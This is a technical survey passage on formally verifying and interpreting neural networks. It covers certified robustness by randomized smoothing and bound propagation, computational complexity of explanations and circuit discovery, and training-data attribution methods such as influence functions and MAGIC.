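In the XOR network, let f give class 0 when y is below 0.5 and class 1 otherwise. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, f gives a noisy input class 0 with probability 0.9998. The formula gives a radius of 0.35, which matches the true distance to the nearest input with y = 0.5.

The guarantee applies to g, however, and g can be a worse classifier than f. With σ = 1, the noise blurs the four cases together so much that g outputs 0 for all of them, including the two where the right answer is 1. Someone who wants the guarantee has to use g's answer and choose a σ small enough for g to remain accurate.

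The other drawback is that the method needs many samples. The tester doesn't know p exactly and estimates it by running f on n noisy copies of the input. Even if all n copies receive the same class, the tester can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). This gives a radius of 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies, all assigned the same class.

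These figures are the same for a network of any size. Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so interdependence inside the network cannot weaken the guarantee. Each run of a larger network takes more computation, but the number of runs needed depends only on how consistent its outputs are.

### Proofs about attention and next tokens

Transformers are hard to verify partly because an attention head multiplies quantities that all depend on the same input. But some of the interdependence in attention is useful, since a head's weights for the different tokens must add up to 1.

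*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights. Suppose a verifier has shown that the first is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both equal 0.5, so they do not prove that the head attends most to the first token. But attention weights must sum to 1, and the three minimum values add up to exactly 1, so every weight must be at its minimum and the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

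Their method uses this constraint and tracks how different tokens depend on the same changes. They tested it on the second layer of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, by trying to prove which token a head attends to most. The method succeeded in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for interval bounds. A search for counterexamples showed that no method could have exceeded 95 per cent.

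They also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Tracking every dependence required too much computation, so for the second layer they kept only 128 of 6,144 terms and bounded the rest more loosely. The success rate was 47.9 per cent, although the search had found counterexamples in only 21.9 per cent of cases. Much of the gap comes from the dependences they dropped.

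For GPT-2's actual output, the method tried to certify that the most likely next token would stay the same. On 45 of 50 prompts, it certified that this token would stay ahead of the rest of the top 20 candidates. It certified the same against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens on 20 of the 50 prompts. These certificates are not strict proofs, which would need a guaranteed bound on the method's error. The method instead estimates part of that error from samples and doubles the estimate for safety. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 tests on the two models.

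### What "nearby" means for text

Small changes are harder to define for text than for images, because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. They certified that GPT-2's next token stays the same when each number moves by up to 0.002. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary, even the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one number. If GPT-2's vocabulary is similar, the certified region around a prompt contains no other text, so the certificate would not cover any change of wording. It could still be useful against someone who can alter the model's internal numbers directly.

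Smoothing has the same difficulty. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions instead. In the simplest version, a program deletes each token with probability q, leaving a gap in its place, and takes a vote over many shortened copies. If someone replaces r tokens, the program deletes all of them with probability qʳ, and the shortened copy is then the same as it would have been without the replacements. A leading class that had probability p before the replacements must therefore keep a probability of at least p − (1 − qʳ). If p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, this bound stays above ½ for up to five replaced tokens.

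The guarantee requires the model to answer from only a tenth of the text. It also covers any five replacements, including ones that should change the answer. Replacing "now" with "not" in "the patient is now allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning, and a model that gave the same advice in both cases would be dangerous. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to make the guarantee follow meaning more closely by filtering the input and computing the certified radius for the filtered text.

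Another option is to define nearby texts as those that have the same meaning. A sentence of 20 words with five acceptable choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, too many to test one at a time. Ladner and Althoff therefore propose enclosing the number lists that represent each word's synonyms in the smallest convex region that contains them, and verifying all combinations together. These regions also include points between synonyms that correspond to no word, so a proof could fail because of an input that doesn't correspond to any text.

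The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP already use a similar idea. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the region is a box that contains many rewordings of that sentence. α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was stable in 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But these results cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

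According to Ladner and Althoff, verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model in this way. Better verifiers would not be enough either, because the property they try to prove is often false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym from a list, GPT-2's most likely next token changed 21 per cent of the time. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a different wording can call for a different continuation. A property that separated harmless changes from real faults would have to concern the meaning of the output, and nobody has a formal definition of that for ordinary text.

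## How much computation exact answers need

Verifiers sometimes run out of time on networks far smaller than a language model. Better programs help, but some questions will probably stay hard for mathematical reasons. Complexity theory studies how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, here the size of the network and its input.

### Four classes of problem

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for a problem of size n stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³. Deciding whether a network's output on one input exceeds 0.5 is in P, because it only requires running the network on that input and checking the result.

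A problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the evidence may take far longer. Whether any input in a given region changes the classification is an NP problem, because one such input proves a "yes". A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. Whether every input in the region keeps its class is a coNP problem, because one counterexample proves a "no". A "yes" to this second question may have no short proof.

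The class Σ2p (sigma-two-p) is one level higher. It contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, such as whether a player has a move that leaves the opponent with no winning reply. Even checking a proposed choice can be as hard as any problem in coNP.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the results below assume this. These results describe worst cases, so an algorithm must be slow on some networks but may be fast on many others. Unlike the halting problem, all these problems can be solved by an algorithm given enough time.

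### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a fault is NP-complete. A fault here is an input within stated limits that leads to an output within stated limits, such as a range of unsafe values. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete.

The search is in NP because a pattern of active and inactive neurons can serve as evidence that a suitable input exists. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input or rules one out in polynomial time. A network without ReLUs has only one pattern, so its search problem is in P. A network with n hidden neurons may have 2ⁿ patterns to try.

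To show that the search is as hard as anything in NP, the notes turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and asks whether any choice of true and false makes every clause true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, each clause becomes a neuron:

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. A clause containing "not x₁" uses 1 − x₁ in place of x₁. The output is the sum of the k clause values, so it equals k exactly when every clause is true. Further neurons rule out fractional inputs by computing ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 for each input, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. A program that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output k would solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

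*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple limits on inputs and outputs.

Smooth functions such as tanh may make exact answers even harder to compute. The lecture notes show that deciding every statement in their specification language for networks with such functions is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. As of April 2026, it was unknown whether any algorithm could solve that problem. Real computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so a program could in principle try every input, but there are too many inputs for this to be practical.

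### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input parts whose values fix the output, whatever values the other parts take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of anything else in it.

In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) gives 0. Fixing only x₁ = 1 doesn't guarantee this output, because changing x₂ to 0 gives 1. Fixing only x₂ = 1 fails in the same way, so the only sufficient reason contains both inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs have a Shapley value of 0, so a sufficient reason can show that an output depends on certain inputs even when their attribution scores are 0.

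The neuron h₂ has smaller sufficient reasons if the inputs can only be 0 or 1. At (0, 1), x₁ = 0 is enough to keep it inactive. At (0, 0), either input alone is enough, so there are two smallest sufficient reasons and no basis for choosing between them.

Checking a proposed sufficient reason is easy for a single-layer perceptron, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 1, the check sets each free input to the value that lowers the sum most, which is 0 for a positive weight and 1 for a negative one. If the sum is still at least zero, no values of the free inputs can change the output. One calculation is enough because each input's effect on the sum is independent of the others.

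In a multilayer network, the most damaging value for one feature can depend on the values of the others, and checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues show that such networks can compute any logical formula. If the formula is true for the given input, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

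Finding a smallest sufficient reason also requires a search over sets of inputs. For a perceptron, it is enough to rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the output and take them from the top until they guarantee it. For a multilayer network, the problem is Σ2p-complete, since it involves deciding whether some small set of inputs guarantees the output however the others are filled in.

| Question about one output | Decision tree | Single-layer perceptron | Multilayer network |
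|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k parts? | NP-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Can changing at most k parts change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions give the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P in the last row contains counting problems, and its hardest members are thought to be harder than anything in Σ2p.

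These results support part of the argument from interdependence. The questions in the first three rows are easy for a perceptron, whose inputs contribute separately, but the hidden layers of a multilayer network make them hard. However, the table is a poor guide to whether people can understand a model. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which Søgaard used as his example of a transparent model. Counting is also hard for perceptrons, even though their inputs don't interact before the final threshold.

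A user who doesn't need the smallest reason can avoid the search over sets. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* describes a procedure that starts with every input part fixed and goes through them one at a time, freeing a part only if those still fixed are sufficient without it. For n parts this takes n checks, which a verifier can attempt. Removing any part from the resulting set would lose the guarantee.

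### When one output is harder than all of them

A global sufficient reason is a set of input parts that determines the output for every input, while a local one is a reason for a single output. Finding a smallest global reason is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer networks. Finding a smallest local reason is in P for perceptrons but Σ2p-complete for multilayer networks, so it is easier than the global problem for perceptrons and harder for multilayer networks.

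The reversal happens because a network has only one minimal global sufficient reason. A part belongs to it exactly when changing that part alone would change the output for some input, so a program can test the parts one by one. The number of minimal reasons for a single output can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, so a program looking for the smallest may have to compare many of them.

However, the global set is often less useful. For h₂ it contains both inputs, although x₁ = 0 alone determines the output at (0, 1). We therefore shouldn't take the global problem being easier as a reason to study the whole network before checking one output.

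Some questions about multilayer networks are easier to answer for a single output than for all inputs. A part of the input is locally necessary if every sufficient reason for the output contains it. When inputs are 0 or 1, changing that part and running the network once is enough to test this, but deciding whether the part is necessary for every input is coNP-complete. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete whether the reason is for one input or for all of them.

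Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, bring these questions into one framework and relax the guarantee. They look for the smallest set of parts that, when fixed, preserves the output with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 recovers the strict definition.

A local probability can fall when more inputs are fixed. Take h₂ at (1, 0), where it is inactive, and let any free input be 0 or 1 with equal probability. With nothing fixed, h₂ stays inactive with probability 0.75. Fixing x₁ = 1 lowers this to 0.5, and fixing both inputs raises it to 1. A program that rejects one set of fixed inputs therefore can't conclude that all smaller sets fail too. Averaged over all four input points, the probability rises steadily, from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with one input fixed and 1 with both.

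Bassan and colleagues prove that the global average never falls as more parts are fixed. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal global set in polynomial time for any model it can run, including a neural network. It can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The local versions are NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest. This difficulty lies in finding a set, since a program can check a proposed one against the dataset by running the network on each matching example.

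### Finding circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is said to carry out some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are also part of every transformer. They call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are switched off.

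Finding a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons is NP-complete for one input and Σ2p-complete for all inputs. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it for one input, but checking it for all inputs requires a search for counterexamples. Programs can also translate the one-input problem into a logic problem like 3SAT, for which good solvers exist.

The local search is still hard for shallow networks. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons, or by at most a percentage that the user can set as low as they like. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes an output is also NP-complete, as is the corresponding problem for patching.

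Adolfi and colleagues found an easier problem, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones. The search puts the neurons in a list and ablates them from the top. If ablating all of them changes the output, there must be a point in the list where ablating one more neuron changes it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons.

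A circuit that is sufficient for one input can still be misleading. In the XOR network at (1, 1), switching off both hidden neurons leaves the output at 0, so the empty circuit counts as sufficient. Requiring the circuit to match the full network on nearby inputs can reveal the problem. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the full network's output ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, while the empty circuit always gives 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, the empty circuit fails and both neurons are needed.

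### Circuits with proofs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to prove this kind of agreement. Verifiers normally examine one network, so the method joins the original network and a copy of the circuit into one network that feeds both the same input. In the copy, everything outside the circuit has a fixed value such as zero. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ everywhere in the region.

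The choice of fixed value could affect the result, so a second version of the encoding gives the circuit the original input but lets the full network receive any input in the region. The components outside the circuit copy their activity from the full network. A proof now means that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every replacement activity that the region can produce.

The remaining task is to make the circuit small, and "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components whose values combine by XOR (written ⊕):

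v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the whole network simply outputs x₂. Several circuits give the same output for every input:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
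| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In the first circuit, v₁ is essential, but v₆ is always 0 and has no effect. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal.) In the second, v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. The third has no removable part but is twice the size of the fourth.

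The last two circuits also suggest different explanations. One copies x₂, while the other computes it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both circuits are exact, so proving that a circuit works doesn't show that it is the only correct account of the output.

The simplest search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that the verifier can prove harmless. It always ends with a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working one. The example violates this condition, since v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when a circuit must pass both versions of the test, the region for replacement activity includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of activities from different inputs is also possible.

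The last requirement is hard to meet, and the XOR network does not meet it near (1, 1), where h₁ = 2.2 and h₂ = 0.8 are each possible but never occur together. Interdependence can therefore remove the guarantee that the circuit is minimal, but any proof that the circuit matches the network still holds.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and filters in the networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). A filter detects a pattern anywhere in an image. They compared circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits that α,β-CROWN had proved to match the network throughout a region. Each method produced 100 circuits per dataset.

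| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Average size, proved | Robust, proved | Average time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each, but most failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits needed only about one to three more components on average. In the test with varying replacement activity, between 33 and 63 per cent of the ordinary circuits were robust, and proofs took up to 90 minutes on average.

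A slower algorithm computes a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit, given the same condition about adding components. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of this size, so that circuit was the smallest possible, even though finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. The method works only on networks that verifiers can handle.

### From hard to impossible

The hardness proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and training may rarely produce similar ones. α,β-CROWN solved most of the instances in the 2026 competition, even though the general problem is NP-complete. It solved a much smaller share of those involving small vision transformers, which shows that ordinary networks can be difficult too. Adolfi and colleagues say trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it.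 Even so, they write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models".

Accepting an approximate answer reduces the computation needed for some questions. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always count the completions that preserve a multilayer network's output to within a small percentage of the true number. But testing 10,000 random completions is enough to estimate the share that preserve the output to within about one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, for a network of any size. Such a sample would almost certainly miss a single completion among 2¹⁰⁰ that changes the output, so it can't replace a proof where one failure would be serious.

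Narrowing the question can also reduce the computation needed. If only ten inputs are free and each can be 0 or 1, a program can try all 1,024 combinations. Adolfi and colleagues show that testing whether removing any combination of suspected components changes an output is feasible when few components are suspected. Twenty suspected components give about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

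Restricting the inputs to realistic ones can make the problem harder. For example, a decision tree might distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels may fail as a sufficient reason only because the tree's answer changes when the other pixels are filled in to look like a cat, which is an image the tree will never receive. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens when a second model excludes such inputs. Finding a minimal sufficient reason for the tree alone takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard if the second model is a neural network, because any explanation then has to take that network into account.

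Another option is to build models that are easy to check. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, giving about 4.3 billion combinations. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were needed over all combinations. The classifier is a decision tree in which each leaf covers a box of inputs with the same prediction, so comparing the boxes in pairs was enough to prove this without trying every combination. By contrast, checking whether even one input can be removed from an arbitrary logical circuit is coNP-complete.

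Designing a neural network so that it is easy to check exactly can also limit what it can compute. For example, removing every ReLU would make the search for faults solvable in polynomial time, but the resulting network couldn't compute XOR.

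## Tracing an output to training examples

The checks in the previous sections examine the network after training. Someone who doubts an output may also want to know which training examples it depends on, and whether those examples all came from one source, as the COVID-19 detectors' positive scans did.

The usual measure of an example's effect on an output is training-data influence, which is how much the output changes when the model is retrained without that example. Measuring it for every document in a corpus of 100 million would take 100 million training runs. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, estimate this change using only one trained model.

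### The influence-function formula

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the derivation in full. Let L(θ, z) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all n examples. Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n)·[L(θ, z₁) + … + L(θ, zₙ)] + ε·L(θ, z)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original training, and ε = −1/n removes the example. The method computes how fast the best parameters change with ε at ε = 0, then estimates their values at ε = −1/n by assuming that this rate stays constant.

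1. At a minimum, the gradient of the expression above is zero.
2. When ε changes slightly, θ must shift to keep the gradient at zero. This requires H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss.
3. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(θ*, z).
4. Removing the example changes ε by −1/n, so the parameters shift by about (1/n)·H⁻¹∇L(θ*, z).
5. If φ is a measure of the output, multiplying this shift by the gradient of φ gives

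change in φ ≈ (1/n)·∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Researchers usually set φ to the loss on the output being traced. A positive result then means that removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported it.

The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training example pulls the parameters towards values that reduce the loss on that example, and at the minimum these pulls balance. If an example is removed, the parameters move until the remaining pulls balance again, and they may move further where the loss is flatter. One example's influence therefore depends on all the others, which the formula accounts for through the Hessian.

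For example, a model might have a single parameter θ, which it predicts every time, and a loss of ½(θ − z)² on an example z. Training on 0, 0, 0 and 4 gives the mean, θ* = 1. Without the 4, the mean is 0, so the true shift is −1. In the formula, H = 1 because the second derivative of every loss is 1, and the gradient for the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3, so the predicted shift is ¼ · 1 · (−3) = −0.75.

The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature from all four examples, although only three remain after the removal. For a mean of n numbers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with a million numbers the error is one part in a million. The serious difficulties with networks are the size of the Hessian and the assumptions behind the derivation.

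### Replacing the Hessian

A network with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which is far too large to store or invert. Practical methods replace it with something simpler, and many also compress each gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian. An example scores highly if training on it would push the parameters in a similar direction to training on the output. TrackStar uses compressed gradients to estimate which directions are common across many texts, and gives those directions less weight. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and 365 million training passages.

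K-FAC approximates the real curvature more closely. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC approximates this part with two tables of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. This treats the inputs and those gradients as statistically independent and ignores curvature that involves two layers at once. The method is practical to compute partly because it discards some of the interdependence between components. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate of the amount of curvature in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

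### Three assumptions that networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. Engineers usually stop training earlier, so the examples' gradients do not sum to zero even before one example is removed.

It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single best point, but a network's loss is flat in some directions. In the XOR network, doubling the weights into h₁ and halving the output weight on h₁ leaves y unchanged for every input, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Infinitely many weight settings therefore have the same loss, and the Hessian has no inverse. The loss may also curve downwards in other directions.

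*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual fix, which replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no downward curvature, and adds a small constant in every direction. The inverse then exists, but the change alters what the formula estimates. It now estimates how the model would respond if the loss on one example rose or fell while a penalty kept the parameters and outputs close to their present values. Retraining from scratch involves no such penalty.

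The last assumption is that repeating the training would give the same model. In practice, a network starts from random parameters and sees its examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore studies how removing examples changes the distribution of results over many runs. One example's effect can be much smaller than the variation between runs. If it is a tenth of the standard deviation, detecting it reliably takes nearly 1,600 runs with the example and as many without it.

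In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead fix the starting parameters, the order of the training examples and every other source of randomness. They ask how this particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data, which is what someone checking one of its outputs needs to know.

### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods follow the training steps, so they don't need to assume that the model is at a minimum. Suppose the one-number model starts at θ = 0 and trains on each number once, moving θ halfway towards that number. If the 4 comes last, θ ends at 2. If the 4 comes first, θ goes to 2, then 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Without the 4, θ stays at 0, so removing the 4 changes the result by −2 if it came last and by −0.25 if it came first.

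The influence-function formula gets this backwards. Applied to the final parameters, it gives −0.5 when the 4 comes last and about −0.94 when it comes first. Following the training steps gives the right answer in both cases, because it accounts for each later step halving the shift the 4 caused. In general, a step with learning rate η multiplies an earlier shift by I − ηH, where H is evaluated at that step.

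Calculating exactly how a training example's effect carries through training requires the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network on which anyone had done this had 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, needs only a few saved checkpoints because it divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It can also handle a model trained in several stages, such as on general text and then on instructions.

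MAGIC computes the exact derivative of an output with respect to each training example's weight by working backwards through the whole training run. It saves memory by storing a few states and recomputing the others. The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so engineers have to modify them first. Starting the trace a few hundred steps into training often helps, but examples from the skipped steps then receive no score.

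| Method | What it uses in place of the Hessian or retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing | One gradient per example |
| TrackStar | Statistics of the compressed gradients | One extra pass over the data |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One extra pass |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with corrected curvature | Two extra passes |
| SOURCE | EK-FAC at several checkpoints | Six times EK-FAC for six checkpoints |
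| MAGIC | The training run itself | Three to five times the cost of training, per output |

MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single processor to trace one output of a small image classifier, and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. MAGIC needs more computation for each further output, while EK-FAC needs hardly any more. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation for many outputs by tracing combinations of them together. Tracing a single output of a model that took months to train still takes several times as much computation as the original training.

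### Comparing the scores with retraining

The standard test retrains the model without each of several random groups of examples and ranks the groups by the actual change in the output. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between this ranking and the method's predicted ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1 per cent of the data at a time, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the image classifier, and existing methods scored 0.25. On a language model with 2 billion parameters during instruction training, MAGIC scored 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed 20 per cent of the data.

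Those results do not extend to every training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step as MAGIC carried it back through training. Over the whole run, that growth multiplies it by more than 10⁵², which exceeds the largest number the common 32-bit format can hold, and nearly 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but they agreed with retraining little better than chance (0.22 and 0.17 in two runs).

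Over stretches of 100 steps, the scores for a model with 152 million parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. So the method worked only for the effect of recent examples on the model soon afterward. The rankings were also specific to one run. With a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues traced errors in data attribution to their sources. The largest correctable source was a mismatch between training algorithms. Most attribution methods assume plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 in one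 setting. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at a high learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at a low one.

Nearly all the remaining error came from treating each training step's response as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining, so scores for examples seen early in training are the least reliable. Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining and has a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. A checker could use it to discard the least reliable scores.

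### Examples that depend on each other

Training examples can be redundant in the same way as components. If the one-number model trains on 0, 0, 4 and 4, its answer is 2. Removing one 4 shifts the answer by −⅔, but removing both shifts it by −2, three times as much. In a language model, redundancy can hide an example's effect almost completely. If fifty web pages state a fact, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all fifty erases the fact from the model.

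Adding examples produces the opposite error. Two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, but adding both has about the same effect as adding one, so summing their scores counts their shared effect twice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by including a term for each pair in the group. Its method predicted the effects of removing groups substantially better than earlier influence-based methods on six combinations of model and data. The number of pairs is manageable within a chosen group, but a corpus of a million examples has about 500 billion pairs.

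Lee and colleagues found that averaging individual scores can hide the joint effect of a group of training examples. Worked arithmetic examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. But when the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Part of this effect may be due to layout, because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

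### Retraining without a property

Another test of influence scores is whether they pick out examples known to support an answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes these retrieval tests from tests of whether the scores predict the effects of retraining. Early results were discouraging. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. But when retrieval fails, the method may have missed the source, or the model may have learned the fact from something else.

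In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen published a study to separate these possibilities. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and divided the training text into sentences with and without it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property, and kept only the test questions that the first got right and the second got wrong. Then they checked whether GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct version ("The boy hurt himself").

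For grammar, K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on all four constructions, but its success varied. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of its ten top-ranked sentences had the right property. The figure was at most 51 per cent for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, and for a rule about word order in questions. It was only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself", which BM25, an ordinary word-matching search, found perfectly.

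Facts were harder to trace. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and the Wikipedia experiment had only 261 facts that the full model got right and the other got wrong. At best, 26 per cent of the top ten sentences for these facts mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC, 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the scoring favours very short texts.

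The 26 per cent figure may understate the methods' success. For less common names, Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, so some of the "misses" were in the text whose removal erased the fact. Many of the grammar misses also looked relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The researchers used one random seed and small models, and did not retrain without these indirect examples to see whether they mattered.

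### Evidence that does not look like evidence

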